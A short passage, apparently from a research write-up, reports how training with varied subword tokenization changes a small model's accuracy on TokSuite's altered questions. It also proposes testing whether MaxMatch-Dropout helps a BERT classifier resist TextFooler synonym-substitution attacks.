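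The closest evidence comes from tests of the small model on TokSuite's altered questions. Training on varied subword cuts from the start raised its accuracy from 29.3% to 41.5% on wrong-key typos and from 35% to 50% on historical spellings. On questions with similar words, the category nearest to synonym substitution, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 46.0%. These percentages match 20 and 17 correct answers out of 37, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

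A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a BERT classifier on the same reviews, one with standard tokenization and one with MaxMatch-Dropout, and run TextFooler against both. If the second copy resisted better, the attack must have relied partly on how the tokenizer splits the substituted words.
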